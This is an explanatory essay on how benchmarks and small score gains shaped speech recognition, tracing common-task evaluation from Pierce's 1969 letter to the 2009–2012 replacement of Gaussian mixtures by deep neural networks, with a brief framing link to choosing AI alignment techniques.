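# Why some small benchmark gains change a whole field and others do not, and what this means for alignment techniques

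## What is a shared benchmark, and what do "small gain" and "paradigm shift" mean?

In machine learning, programs learn a task from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. Researchers mostly compare their methods on benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed task with a test set and a score, so anyone with a method for the task can compare it with others. A new method usually beats the old best score by a little, and the field's methods change little. Occasionally, a result on one narrow task comes just before a whole field changes its methods. The best-known case is speech recognition, where around 2010 deep neural networks began to displace the statistical models that researchers had been refining for decades.

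A few results change a whole field and most do not, partly because of the evidence and partly because of people, money and machines. The reasons also matter for AI alignment, the work of making AI systems act as their developers and users intend, because developers have to decide which techniques to build into their models, often with only some narrow experiments to go on.

### One benchmark, up close

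MNIST is a collection of small grey images of handwritten digits, and the task is to name the digit in each one. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, use it to show what a benchmark consists of: a problem, a standard set of data with separate training and evaluation parts, a metric, and a public ranking. A researcher trains a model on 60,000 images that come with the right answers, runs it on 10,000 test images that it has not seen, and counts the mistakes. Written out, the score is

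$$\hat{R}(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(f(x_i), y_i)$$

where $f$ is the model, $x_i$ is one of the $n$ test images and $y_i$ is the digit it really shows. For MNIST, $\ell$ is 1 if the model gets the image wrong and 0 if it gets it right, so the whole expression is just the share of test images that the model got wrong.

The test images have to stay out of training, because otherwise a model could score well by memorising the answers. Organisers of formal competitions keep the test set hidden for this reason. MNIST's test set has been public for decades, so researchers are trusted not to train on it. Freiesleben and Zezulka add that the test images should be a random sample from a single source, and that there should be enough of them. If these conditions hold, the score is a decent estimate of how often the model will go wrong on new images from that source. Broader claims, such as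 that the model can read a doctor's prescription or that the field is getting better at vision, may be true, but they need further assumptions and evidence.

Sharing the data matters as much as hiding part of it. Orr and Kang (2024), in *AI as a Sport*, trace data sharing to the early 1960s, when two Bell Laboratories researchers, Highleyman and Kamentsky, got 50 people to write out the alphabet and the ten digits. Highleyman then offered to mail the 1,800 characters to anyone who asked. Until then, each laboratory had tested its methods on its own samples, so the results were of little use to anyone else. One method with a published accuracy of 78.4% reached only 19.6% on the Bell Labs characters. Bledsoe, who had helped invent that method, later trained it on characters from 40 of the writers and tested it on those from the other ten. Orr and Kang think this is probably the first documented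 split between training and test data.

### Absolute and relative gains

A baseline is the existing method against which a researcher measures a new one. The two common ways to state the gain over it can give very different impressions.

| Baseline's error | New method's error | Absolute gain | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 18% | 2 points | 10% |
| 4% | 3% | 1 point | 25% |
| 0.13% | 0.12% | 0.01 point | about 8% |

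The absolute gain is the difference between the two error rates. The relative gain is that difference as a share of the baseline's error rate. The last row roughly matches MNIST, where the best methods get about 99.87% of the images right. That leaves 13 mistakes in 10,000, so one more correct digit could set a new record.

Which figure is more useful depends on the reader's question. Someone who dictates letters cares how many words come out wrong, so the absolute gain is more useful to them. A researcher who wants to know whether a new idea has much effect may care more about how much of the remaining error it removed. A relative gain also depends on whether it is calculated from error or accuracy. The first row shows a 10% relative reduction in error, but the same result raises accuracy from 80% to 82%, a relative gain of only 2.5%. From here on, "relative gain" always means the relative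 reduction in error.

### From Pierce's letter to the common task

The habit of running a whole research programme this way comes largely from speech recognition. It began with an attack on the field by John Pierce, a senior research executive at Bell Labs. Pierce had supervised the team that developed the transistor, and in 1966 he had chaired the committee whose report ended US government funding for machine translation. In 1969 he published a letter, "Whither Speech Recognition?", in the *Journal of the Acoustical Society of America*. *Fred Jelinek* (2010), Mark Liberman's obituary of the man who did most to answer Pierce, quotes the letter at length.

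Some of Pierce's letter is abuse. He wrote that speech recognition attracted money much as schemes for extracting gold from the sea did, and that "to sell suckers, one uses deceit and offers glamour." His more serious charge was that researchers did not build on each other's work. The typical researcher built an elaborate system that did very little or failed for unclear reasons, and the next researcher started again. Pierce called the work "an experience, not an experiment." He also thought a general phonetic typewriter was impossible without something like a native speaker's intelligence and knowledge of English. That prediction now looks wrong, since usable dictation arrived by other means, but his complaint about method was a good one.

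Most American companies and universities then either left the field or retreated to small problems, such as recognising isolated words from one speaker. But ARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency (later DARPA), tried a large project on speech understanding in the early 1970s. People who were around at the time disagree on how it went. Liberman, in the 2015 slides *Why Human Language Technology (almost) works*, says it ran for three years, seemed to fail and lost its funding, and that there was no US research funding for speech recognition or translation from 1975 to 1986. Fred Jelinek, in *The Dawn of Statistical ASR and MT* (2009), remembers a six-year project that ARPA declared a success because it "met its goals." That two well-placed experts disagree on whether a major programme worked supports Pierce's argument.

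Jelinek was an information theorist who went to IBM for a summer job in 1972 and stayed to run its speech group. (IBM's motive, by Jelinek's account, was a worry that customers would soon have all the computing power they needed. Speech recognition looked like something that would use up a lot more.) The group treated speech as a message that had passed through a noisy channel. Given a stretch of sound $A$, the recogniser should pick the word sequence

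$$\hat{W} = \arg\max_W P(A \mid W)\,P(W)$$

The acoustic model estimates the first factor, how likely the sound would be if someone had spoken those words. The language model estimates the second, how likely anyone is to say those words at all. Jelinek's group coined both terms. Both models got their probabilities from data. The language model's, for instance, came from counting three-word sequences in a large body of text.

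With this setup, researchers could change one component, rerun the recogniser on the same recordings, and see whether the errors went down. Liberman thinks that was the way out of Pierce's trap. The IBM group also measured how hard its test was, using perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words the recogniser has to choose between at each step. The ARPA teams had used the average number of words that could come next, which Jelinek regarded as a false measure. By Jelinek's figures, IBM's first artificial test language had a perplexity of about 7, and the ARPA one had 2.

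In the mid-1980s Charles Wayne, on loan to DARPA from the National Security Agency, made this way of working a condition of funding. The research groups helped define a task in detail. The government's standards institute, now NIST, wrote the scoring software and published it at the start, along with training data and some practice test data. It held back the real test data for periodic evaluations. When the results came out, each group had to explain its methods to DARPA and to its competitors. Researchers call this kind of arrangement a shared task or common task.

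Few people liked shared testing at first. Sceptics who agreed with Pierce said that measurement would not turn water into gasoline, and researchers complained that it was like being back in first grade. But according to Liberman, the researchers who had objected to being tested twice a year were soon testing themselves every hour, because scoring was automatic and free. Even groups without DARPA funding joined.

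Common tasks appealed to funders because, after Pierce's letter, nobody running a research budget wanted to look like the sucker it described. A common task let a programme manager start a speech project without relying on the researchers' own account of it, then keep it funded by pointing to an error rate that fell every year, even without a successful product. Orr and Kang stress that people outside the field could follow such a number. The timing also helped. Kenneth Church recalls in *A Pendulum Swung Too Far* (2011) that the field was in a funding slump around 1990, which made it unusually receptive to anything that promised reliable results.

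Researchers' habits changed almost completely. Liberman found that none of the 34 presentations at a 1983 conference on applied language processing used a published data set or a formal metric. All 274 presentations at the field's main conference in 2010 used published data and published evaluation methods. Church, who had fought for the change, came to think it had left too little room for anything else.

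### Most progress is small

Liberman's slides also summarize thirty years of experience with common tasks. Error rates fall by a fixed percentage each year until they approach a floor that depends on the task and the quality of the data. Progress usually comes from many small improvements, and "improvement by 1% is a reason to break out the champagne."

A fixed percentage reduction in error is a relative gain, and relative gains compound. Suppose a field starts at 20% error and removes a tenth of what remains every year. The gain is 2 points in the first year and less than 0.8 of a point in the tenth, but by then the error is about 7%. Liberman does not specify whether the 1% gain worth celebrating is relative or in percentage points. If it is relative, 69 such gains in a row would halve the error, though each would look small.

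This is one participant's summary, not a count. Liberman is also hardly neutral, since he helped found the Linguistic Data Consortium, which distributes the data for many of these tasks. But Church, who is much less happy with where the field ended up, describes the same pattern of fifteen years spent picking "low hanging fruit" with a fairly steady stream of results. The decline was not smooth everywhere. According to Liberman's slides, the error rate on Switchboard, a collection of recorded telephone conversations, had stalled at 20–30% around 2000. Still, he wrote in 2010 that speech recognition had become quite workable without any major breakthrough.

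In a normal year, a benchmark produces small gains that change nothing, so only the unusual gain that reorganises a field needs special explanation.

### Paradigm shifts without theories

Speech researchers were arguing about the phrase "paradigm shift" well before neural networks took over. At a National Academy of Sciences colloquium in the early 1990s, John Makhoul and Richard Schwartz said that their field had just been through one, because an ordinary workstation could now accurately recognize continuous speech from any speaker in real time, with a medium-sized vocabulary. Stephen Levinson, who led the discussion and wrote it up in *Speech Recognition Technology*, thought this a misuse of the term. The historian of science Thomas Kuhn had popularized it to describe scientific revolutions, and Makhoul was describing steady technical progress on faster computers.

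Levinson argues from an example in astronomy. Astronomers who put the Earth at the centre could predict the positions of the planets very well by piling circles upon circles, even better than a crude version of the newer theory could. The newer theory added forces, which explained why the planets move as they do. (This history is a little loose, since Kepler's ellipses soon gave better predictions as well.) Levinson thought the equivalent step for speech would be to make meaning the central problem and get the transcription as a by-product.

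Both standards are awkward for an engineering field. Makhoul and Schwartz's is too loose, because a system that crosses some threshold of usefulness may not change how anyone works. Levinson's is too strict, because it would exclude the main example, the arrival of deep networks in speech recognition, which left transcription as the goal. A more useful definition is a change in the method that most of a field builds on, which also changes the field's tools, what newcomers learn and which problems count as open.

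Language modelling at IBM and after includes both small gains and a paradigm shift. Jelinek describes how a colleague, Slava Katz, found a better way to estimate the probability of word sequences that the training text rarely or never contains. It advanced the state of the art until Kneser-Ney smoothing superseded it. Throughout, people kept counting short word sequences, and nobody had to learn a new way of working. The move from hand-written rules to statistical models was a paradigm shift. Church and Liberman (2021) recall in *The Future of Computational Linguistics* that the main conference had very few statistical papers in 1990 and very few of any other kind ten years later.

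Kuhn used "paradigm" in several senses. The narrowest is the most useful here: an exemplar, meaning a solved problem that a community widely accepts. *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning* (Dotan and Milli, 2020) builds on this sense to describe shifts between model-types, which are families of models that extract patterns from data in similar ways, such as deep learning or decision trees. Researchers commit to a model-type when they favour it and treat improving it as the way to make progress. Usually an exemplar has moved them to do so, a striking success on one problem that they take as a sign of success on others. Once committed, they work on the problems where their model-type is still weak, look for fixes inside it before looking elsewhere, and build the software and collect the data that it needs.

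All of that resembles work within a Kuhnian paradigm. But according to Dotan and Milli, a model-type is not a theory, so it cannot be refuted. People can only find decision trees, for example, less useful than something else. They can also disagree about what a model-type should be useful for, since those who change model-type often change their minds about which problems matter.

### Pursuit and acceptance

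A shift involves two decisions, which the philosopher Larry Laudan called pursuit and acceptance. Pursuit is deciding that a method is worth working on, before anyone knows whether it is better. Acceptance is treating it as the standard choice. The two decisions need different evidence because they carry different risks. A doctoral student who pursues a bad idea loses a year or two, while a company that accepts one has to rebuild its product around it and then live with the result.

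Dotan and Milli sketch how a model can lose on a benchmark and still be worth pursuing. Model A does better than model B when there is little training data, and B overtakes A when there is a lot, so B loses on a small benchmark. A is the better choice for anyone who needs a working system this year. But a researcher who expects data to become plentiful could reasonably spend the next five years on B, despite its lower score, if B was also improving faster as the data grew.

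Neural networks were in roughly this position for a long time, pursued but with very little acceptance. Church and Liberman note that Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun, two pioneers of deep learning, kept working on them through years when they were out of fashion.

People also sometimes decline to adopt a method that scores better. Jelinek's group found that language models built with decision trees were an improvement, but judged the gain too small for the extra complexity. In 2006 Netflix launched the Netflix Prize, which offered $1 million to anyone who could beat its film recommendation system by 10% on a hidden test set. A team won in 2009 by combining 104 algorithms. Netflix never put the winning entry into service, because the extra accuracy did not seem to justify the engineering work. By then the company had also moved into streaming, and could see what customers watched instead of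 relying on their ratings.

Pursuing a model-type can also produce the evidence for accepting it. When many people commit to a model-type, it gets better tools, more data and more attention to its weak points, and this is part of why its scores improve. Dotan and Milli conclude that the rise of a model-type reinforces itself. If they are right, a method's lead on a benchmark reflects how many people have worked on it as well as how good the idea was, and a new method that few people have worked on may be better than its score indicates.

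## How did deep networks replace Gaussian mixtures in speech recognition?

Between 2009 and 2012, neural networks went from a method that a few speech researchers pursued to one that the big speech companies accepted. The shift began with a gain of 1.4 percentage points on a test so small that many people in the field doubted the gain meant much. Researchers changed one component of the existing systems and left most of the rest alone.

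### The recogniser before the change

Speech recognisers in the 2000s first split the sound into overlapping frames, typically 25 milliseconds long, with a new one starting every 10 milliseconds. They then reduced each frame to a few dozen numbers. One common recipe used 13 numbers for the frame's spectrum and loudness, 13 for how fast those were changing, and 13 for how fast those rates were changing, for a total of 39.

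People lengthen and shorten sounds as they talk, so a recogniser can't assume that a sound lasts a fixed number of frames. The hidden Markov model (HMM) handles this by treating each phone (a basic speech sound, such as the vowel in "cat") as a chain of states, usually three, for its beginning, middle and end. At every frame the speaker either stays in the current state or moves to the next. The states are hidden because the recogniser has only the sound and must work out which state each frame came from.

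For that it needs a score for how well a frame fits a state. For decades the score came from a Gaussian mixture model (GMM):

$$p(x_t \mid s) = \sum_{m} c_{sm}\, \mathcal{N}(x_t;\, \mu_{sm}, \Sigma_{sm})$$

Here $x_t$ is the frame at time $t$ and $s$ is a state. Each $\mathcal{N}$ is a bell curve in 39 dimensions with its own centre $\mu_{sm}$ and spread $\Sigma_{sm}$, and the weights $c_{sm}$ add up to 1. A few dozen bell curves added together can give a good description of all the ways people say the middle of an "a", which a single curve describes badly.

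To judge a whole path $S$ through the states, the GMM-HMM recogniser multiplies these scores by the probabilities of moving from state to state:

$$P(X, S) = \prod_t P(s_t \mid s_{t-1})\; p(x_t \mid s_t)$$

Each path's score also includes the language model's probability for the words the path spells out. Viterbi decoding finds the best path without trying them all, because at each frame it keeps only the best path into each state.

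The formula assumes that the next state depends only on the present one, and that neighbouring frames add no information about a frame once its state is known. Mohamed, Dahl and Hinton call these assumptions unrealistic in *Deep Belief Networks for phone recognition*, but the assumptions keep decoding manageable even with a lot of data.

Large systems were much bigger than this sketch. A phone sounds different depending on the phones before and after it, so engineers gave each phone in each context (a "triphone") its own states, then pooled the states that sounded alike. Microsoft researchers later set out to beat a Gaussian system on Switchboard, a collection of telephone conversations on which error rates had stalled around 2000. That system had 9,304 pooled states with 40 bell curves each, or about 372,000 bell curves and 29.4 million adjustable numbers in total.

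*Deep Neural Networks for Acoustic Modeling in Speech Recognition* (Hinton, Deng and colleagues, 2012), a joint review by groups at Toronto, Microsoft, Google and IBM, explains why Gaussian mixtures were so hard to displace. They are easy to fit, and the fitting can be split across a cluster of computers. Researchers had also learned to cut errors further by adjusting a fitted system to favour the correct transcript over the closest alternatives.

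Gaussian mixtures were an inefficient way to model speech. A small number of moving parts in the throat and mouth produce speech, so real frames probably occupy a thin, curved region in the space of possible frames. Gaussians fit such a region badly. For example, a few numbers define a sphere, but it takes a very large number of simple Gaussians to describe points close to its surface. Each Gaussian also learns only from the small fraction of frames near it. The kind of Gaussian that everyone used, because it took little computation, works best when its input numbers are unrelated. Neighbouring frames are closely related, so these systems gained little from looking at several frames at once.

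### One part out, another in

In the new system, the DNN-HMM, a deep neural network does the scoring. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the outputs of the layer below and squashes it to a number between 0 and 1. "Deep" means that there is more than one such layer between input and output. The network that Mohamed and colleagues built took in 11 neighbouring frames at once, or 429 numbers covering about an eighth of a second. For each HMM state, it output the probability that the speaker was in that state at the middle frame.

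This is the wrong way round for the decoder, which wants the probability of the sound given the state, $p(x \mid s)$. The network gives the probability of the state given the sound, $P(s \mid x)$. Bayes' rule converts one into the other:

$$p(x \mid s) = \frac{P(s \mid x)\, p(x)}{P(s)}$$

The decoder can ignore $p(x)$ because it is the same for every state and so cannot change which path scores highest. $P(s)$ is how often the state occurs in the training data. Converting a network output therefore only requires dividing it by the frequency of its state.

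Suppose silence takes up 20% of all frames and one particular vowel state takes up 0.5%. For some frame, the network gives silence a probability of 30% and the vowel state 10%. Dividing each probability by the state's share of all frames gives silence a score of 1.5 and the vowel state a score of 20. Silence had the higher probability mostly because it is common, which the decoder already accounts for elsewhere. According to Hinton and colleagues, the division makes little difference on some tasks, but it can matter a lot when the training data contain many frames of silence.

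The network also needs training frames labeled with the correct state. Researchers got these labels by running the old GMM-HMM on recordings they already had transcripts for, rather than labeling frames by hand. In later experiments at Microsoft, the more accurate the GMM-HMM was, the more accurate the network became.

The result was almost a drop-in replacement, needing little change to the rest of the system. Researchers had tried the same arrangement about two decades before 2009 with a single hidden layer, but the gains were too small for it to replace Gaussian mixtures.

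### A small result on a small test

TIMIT is a standard set of recorded sentences. Systems are scored on the share of phones, rather than words, that they transcribe incorrectly. The language model can't help much with phones, so weaknesses in the acoustic model show up clearly. TIMIT has only about three hours of training speech, which makes it useful for trying many versions of an idea but too small to prove that one works. Hinton and colleagues acknowledge that gains on TIMIT had often failed to carry over to large vocabularies and messier recordings.

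Abdel-rahman Mohamed and George Dahl, two graduate students at Toronto, and Geoffrey Hinton trained their networks on 462 speakers. They tuned the settings on 50 others and tested the networks on a core test set of 192 sentences from 24 speakers. On a graphics processor, one pass through the training data with error correction took around 13 minutes. Their best network got 23.0% of phones wrong, compared with 24.4% for the best result they found in the literature. The absolute gain was 1.4 points, and the relative gain was just under 6%.

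Even that is a little flattering. The 23.0% is the lowest of several scores on the test set. Three variants of the network were tied on the tuning speakers, at 21.98% to 22.00%, and got 23.0%, 23.4% and 23.7% on the test speakers. Nobody could have known in advance which to pick. On the other hand, the worst deep network in their tables, at just under 24%, still beat the old record. (Whether gaps of this size exceed the noise in a 24-speaker test is a separate problem.)

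Three years later the scoreboard in the four-group review was no clearer:

| System | Phone error on TIMIT |
|---|---|
| Hidden trajectory model (Microsoft) | 24.8% |
| Deep network, random starting weights | 23.4% |
| Deep network, pretrained | 22.4% |
| Best Gaussian system | 21.7% |
| Deep network, pretrained, filter-bank input | 20.7% |

The Gaussian system used techniques that were already standard in large-vocabulary work, and it beat the pretrained network on the usual input. Someone choosing a method by that comparison would have stayed with Gaussian mixtures.

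The network in the last row takes filter-bank inputs, which measure the energy in each band of frequencies. The usual 13 numbers come from one further processing step, used mainly because Gaussians need inputs that are roughly independent of each other. The network doesn't need this independence, and did 1.7 points better without the step. Part of the data preparation that had looked neutral was therefore designed for Gaussian mixtures. The Toronto group had already reached 20.5% error by 2010 with a more elaborate first layer. *Phone Recognition with the Mean-Covariance Restricted Boltzmann Machine* (Dahl, Ranzato and colleagues, 2010) reported this as better than every published result under the same conditions.

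### Two systems with different mistakes

Li Deng, a speech researcher at Microsoft, had a rival system. He had worked on neural networks in the early 1990s but left them for other models because, according to Deng (2015), *Deep Learning for Speech/Language Processing*, slow training and the lack of graphics processors kept the networks small. By 2009 his group had the hidden trajectory model, the one with a 24.8% error rate on TIMIT. It described how the vocal tract moves towards the target position for each sound, and how in quick speech it turns towards the next target before it arrives. The model was accurate on short sounds and easy to interpret. But decoding with it took so much computation that Microsoft could not put it in a product, which Deng (2014), in *Industrial Impact of Deep Learning*, calls "very frustrating."

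In the summer of 2009, Deng invited Hinton to Microsoft, according to *Why Deep Learning Is Suddenly Changing Your Life* (Parloff, 2016). Deng called the approach that came out of the visit a set of "kluges". It used a wide window of frames instead of modelling the movement of the vocal tract, and it worked from sound to states, the reverse of Deng's own models. Because nobody knew how to train a deep network well from scratch, it also used a method of Hinton's for choosing the starting weights.

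In Microsoft's comparison, the network got 23.4% of TIMIT phones wrong and the trajectory model 24.8%, again a difference of 1.4 points, or 5.6% in relative terms. *New Types of Deep Neural Network Learning for Speech Recognition and Related Applications* (Deng, Hinton and Kingsbury, 2013) describes the first result as "only slightly superior" to the best single system of the time. According to the paper, the Microsoft researchers motivated more work when they went on to compare the two systems' errors and found very different patterns.

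The network made many new mistakes on short vowels, in which the speaker never quite reaches the target. Deng attributes this to the 11-frame window, which consists largely of other sounds when the vowel is so short. The trajectory model handled these vowels well because it modelled the movement that shortens them. But the network still made fewer errors overall.

A researcher would understandably find these different errors more encouraging than the score. If the two systems had failed on the same phones, the network would have looked like a slightly better way of extracting the same information. Because they failed on different phones, the network was picking up something that the trajectory model missed. The network's weak spot also had a plausible cause, so it could perhaps be fixed. Decoding with the network took much less computation too, and its arithmetic suited graphics processors.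 So Deng's group had reasons to think the network could improve a lot, while progress on their own model had already stalled. They could make the comparison only because they had a strong, well-understood system of a quite different kind. They had also built that system themselves, so any bias towards it would have made them less likely to favour the network.

The doubts that Deng reports about deep learning for speech are other people's. In December 2009, he, Hinton and Deng's colleague Dong Yu organised a workshop on the subject. One person they invited asked for a week to decide, then replied that it was not worth the flight to Vancouver. Another called it "a crazy idea" and said that using sound waves like the pixels of an image was more like using photons. The audience was more receptive. In the University of Toronto's *Leading breakthroughs in speech recognition software at Microsoft,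 Google, IBM*, Dahl remembers excitement along with "healthy skeptical concern" that the gains would not appear on realistic problems, which was the right worry given TIMIT's record.

### Larger tests

Microsoft invited both students to internships in 2010, and joint papers soon followed. One of them, *Investigation of Full-Sequence Training of Deep Belief Networks for Speech Recognition* (Mohamed, Yu and Deng, 2010), trained the network on whole utterances instead of one frame at a time.

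The first large task was voice search on mobile phones for Microsoft's search engine, Bing. The recordings had background music, accents, hesitations and people talking nearby. On TIMIT the network had 183 outputs, three states for each of 61 phones (speech sounds). For Bing, the team switched to the 761 pooled triphone states that the Gaussian system already used. Deng says they did this at first to protect Microsoft's large investment in decoder software, which hardly needed to change if the states stayed the same. The switch also turned out to be crucial for accuracy.

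With 24 hours of training speech, the network got 30.4% of sentences wrong, compared with 36.2% for a strong Gaussian system on the same data. That is a drop of 5.8 percentage points, or 16% in relative terms.

Dong Yu presented this work on a visit to Microsoft's Beijing laboratory in October 2010, and it intrigued Frank Seide, a researcher there. *Deep-Neural-Network Speech Recognition Debuts* (Knies, 2012) describes how the two then scaled up the method. They applied the Bing recipe unchanged to Switchboard, using 309 hours of training speech. Switchboard is public, so other groups could properly compare their methods with this one. The word error rate, the share of words the system got wrong, fell from 27.4% to 18.5% on one test set and from 23.6% to 16.1% on another, a relative reduction of about 32% on each.

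The Switchboard experiments also took the improvement apart, step by step. These are the word error rates on the first test set:

| System, 309 hours of training speech | Word error |
|---|---|
| Gaussian baseline | 27.4% |
| Network with one hidden layer, single frame | 29.4% |
| The same, with neighbouring frames | 25.7% |
| Seven hidden layers | 19.6% |
| The same, with better training labels | 18.6% |
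| The same, with most weights removed | 18.5% |

A shallow network that saw one frame at a time made more errors than the Gaussian mixtures, but adding neighbouring frames made it slightly better than them. Replacing the shallow network with a deep one cut the error rate by another 6.1 points. Both networks had 45.1 million weights, so size alone can't explain the difference. The final version had two thirds of its weights removed, which left it with about half as many parameters as the Gaussian baseline.

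*Context-Dependent Deep Neural Networks for Large Vocabulary Speech Recognition* (Seide, 2013) put the total gain on Switchboard by then at over 40% and called it "arguably the largest gain" from any single speech recognition technology. Microsoft Research (2013) presented it as the end of more than ten years without improvement, which somewhat understates the progress of Gaussian systems. One with nearly seven times the training data, speaker adaptation and several passes over the recordings had already reached an 18.6% error rate on the first test set. The network matched it with 309 hours of speech and a single pass.

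Peter Lee, then co-head of Microsoft Research, also remembered the early gains as larger than the published ones. He told Parloff that "the very first prototypes" improved accuracy by more than 30%. The first published gains were about 6% on TIMIT and 16% on Bing, and 30% came only with Switchboard.

### Did the advantage grow with data?

Deng orders Microsoft's three tests by amount of data, from TIMIT's 3 hours to Switchboard's 309, and labels the relative gains as roughly 10%, 20% and 30%. He concludes, "the more data, the better!" The error rates on the same slide give relative gains of 5.6%, 16.9% and 33.1%, so the first label is too high, but the gains do increase with the amount of data.

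A gap that widens with data is the kind of reason that Dotan and Milli gave for pursuing a method before it is ahead. But the five large tests in the four-group review don't show a steady rise:

| Task | Training speech | Gaussian error | Network error | Absolute gain | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bing voice search (sentences) | 24 hours | 36.2% | 30.4% | 5.8 points | 16% |
| Broadcast news | 50 hours | 18.8% | 17.5% | 1.3 points | 7% |
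| Switchboard | 309 hours | 27.4% | 18.5% | 8.9 points | 32% |
| YouTube | 1,400 hours | 52.3% | 47.6% | 4.7 points | 9% |
| Google voice input | 5,870 hours | 16.0% | 12.3% | 3.7 points | 23% |

The gains probably varied largely because the baselines differed. The Gaussian systems for broadcast news (IBM's) and YouTube (Google's) adapted to each speaker, and the networks there took the adapted features as input and gained 7% and 9%. The Switchboard and Google voice input baselines were speaker-independent, and the gains were 32% and 23%. A deep network seems to remove much of the difference between speakers in its hidden layers, and Deng and colleagues found that adapting it to individual speakers helped surprisingly little. So part of the network's lead over a speaker-independent Gaussian system was an improvement that Gaussian systems could also get by making extra passes over the recording.

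Other differences also make these results hard to compare. Google's voice input baseline was trained on far more than the network's 5,870 hours, so 23% understates the gain on equal data. The YouTube network had narrower layers than the others to save computation. Bing's figure is a sentence error rate, which counts a sentence as wrong if any word in it is wrong. The TIMIT result, the first point on Deng's line, measures phone errors, and its baseline there is the trajectory model rather than a Gaussian system.

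A fair test would run both methods on the same task with different amounts of training speech. The nearest thing in the review is an IBM experiment on broadcast news, which used a deep network to produce input features for a Gaussian system. With 50 hours of speech, the features cut the error from 18.8% to 17.5%, exactly as much as replacing the Gaussian mixtures did. With 430 hours, they cut it from 16.0% to 15.5%, a relative reduction of only 3%, so the advantage shrank with more data. This experiment used the network differently, so it doesn't refute Deng, but it is a reason to treat his trend as a good guess based on three rather different tests. The trend may well have been correct. Deng later told The Next Platform that in those years "you take just one GPU, dump a load of data there", add a little innovation in the training, and the gain was huge.

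### The trick that turned out to be optional

Unlike earlier networks, the Toronto networks went through a step called pretraining before normal training. At first, pretraining got much of the credit.

Deep networks of the usual S-shaped units can be hard to train. Backpropagation passes an error signal from the output back through the layers and adjusts the weights in proportion to it. At each layer, the signal is multiplied by $h(1-h)$, where $h$ is the unit's output, and this factor is never more than a quarter. After six layers the combined factor is at most about 0.0002, so the lowest layers hardly learn unless the weights make up for it.

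Pretraining gives each layer a sensible start without using any labels. It treats the bottom two layers as a small model called a restricted Boltzmann machine, in which visible units $v_i$ stand for the input and hidden units $h_j$ for the features. In the basic version, where all the units are on or off, every combination has an energy

$$E(v, h) = -\sum_i a_i v_i - \sum_j b_j h_j - \sum_{i,j} v_i h_j w_{ij}$$

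and low-energy combinations are more probable. The $w_{ij}$ are the weights between the layers, and $a_i$ and $b_j$ set how readily each unit turns on by itself. Training shows the machine a piece of real sound, lets it switch on hidden units, has it reconstruct the sound from those units, and then changes each weight by

$$\Delta w_{ij} = \varepsilon\left(\langle v_i h_j\rangle_{\text{data}} - \langle v_i h_j\rangle_{\text{recon}}\right)$$

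where $\varepsilon$ sets the size of the step. The angle brackets are averages of how often the two units are on together, first with real data and then with the reconstruction. When the first layer is ready, its hidden units become the input for the next machine, and so on up the stack. Ordinary training with labels then adjusts the whole network slightly.

Pretraining helped on TIMIT, where a six-layer network had an error rate of 23.4% with random starting weights and 22.4% with pretraining. But it mattered less on bigger tasks. When the Bing team doubled the unlabelled speech for pretraining, sentence accuracy rose from 69.6% to 69.8%. Using the same extra speech with labels for ordinary training raised it to 71.7%. On Switchboard, pretraining accounted for less than one point of a gain of almost nine. A network with only two hidden layers and no pretraining could beat the best Gaussian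 systems if it predicted triphone states.

By the time of the review, Hinton and colleagues thought that most of the gain came from using neighbouring frames and predicting triphone states. A year later Deng and colleagues wrote that pretraining was unnecessary when there was a very large amount of labelled speech. It had mainly given the starting weights roughly the right scale, which could be done more simply, for example by choosing the random weights carefully. According to Deng's slides, researchers at Microsoft came to understand this in the middle of 2010, only months after the workshop. Deng also admits in the slides that the original recipe rested on "a lot of intuitive guesses", because training was too slow for anyone to test each ingredient separately.

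Pretraining still helps when labelled speech is scarce, as in languages with few recordings or in TIMIT, which has only three hours. So the test that got people interested was also the one on which pretraining looked most important. Pretraining still got people to train deep networks on speech at all, and researchers who had insisted on a correct explanation before going further would have waited for no good reason.

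### From interest to adoption

The students took the method to other companies. Navdeep Jaitly, another Toronto student, worked with Google on its voice input system, and Mohamed worked with IBM. Each company tested the network against its own best Gaussian system. The companies had spent years tuning those systems and had no reason to favor the network.

Speed was also an obstacle. A Gaussian recogniser can skip most of its bell curves in each frame, while a network uses nearly all its weights every time. At first, a network took 1.6 seconds to process one second of speech, too slow for a live product. Engineers cut this to 0.21 seconds on an ordinary processor by storing the weights with less precision, and to 0.066 seconds on a graphics processor, without losing accuracy. Training remained a bottleneck because nobody had a good way to spread it over a large cluster.

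In June 2012 Microsoft put deep networks into its audio and video indexing service, which Knies describes as the first commercial product to use them for speech recognition. Lee dates Microsoft's first use to 2011. The gain over the best Gaussian recognisers was 10% to 20%, smaller than the one-third gain on Switchboard. Those Gaussian recognisers adapted to each speaker, which fits the pattern in the five large tests. The network didn't need the extra passes for adaptation and used about 30% less processing time. Google followed in August 2012 with voice search on Android phones. By the end of that year the University of Toronto reported that most of the top speech laboratories were adopting the technology, and Dahl recalled "a lot of initial resistance from the speech community".

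The initial gain was small, a 6% relative improvement on three hours of speech from a benchmark with a poor predictive record. It was enough for Microsoft to bring in two students for a few months, and the error analysis made that a reasonable risk, but it would not have justified replacing a production system. Companies did that only after the gain had reached 16% on real voice searches and about a third on a public benchmark, and after they had measured it on their own data.

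## Why did neural networks fail to win speech recognition in the 1990s?

For most of the 1990s, several groups built "hybrid" speech recognizers that kept the hidden Markov model but replaced the Gaussian mixtures with a neural network, as Microsoft did again in 2010. They tested these systems on benchmarks such as TIMIT and entered them in the US government's evaluations. The results were respectable, but nearly everyone stayed with Gaussian mixtures.

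### The first hybrids

Hervé Bourlard and Nelson Morgan did much of the early work. They used a multilayer perceptron, a network in which each layer feeds only the next, usually with a single hidden layer. Their reasons were similar to those the Toronto and Microsoft groups gave twenty years later. They also pointed out that all the speech sounds share a network's weights, so a detailed model needs fewer weights.

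Researchers knew early on that a phone's neighbours matter too. *Multiple State Context Dependent Phonetic Modeling with MLP*, a paper from SRI International in the early 1990s, describes a hybrid that accounted for them. On Resource Management, a DARPA benchmark, it made 20% fewer word errors than the team's earlier hybrid, which ignored context.

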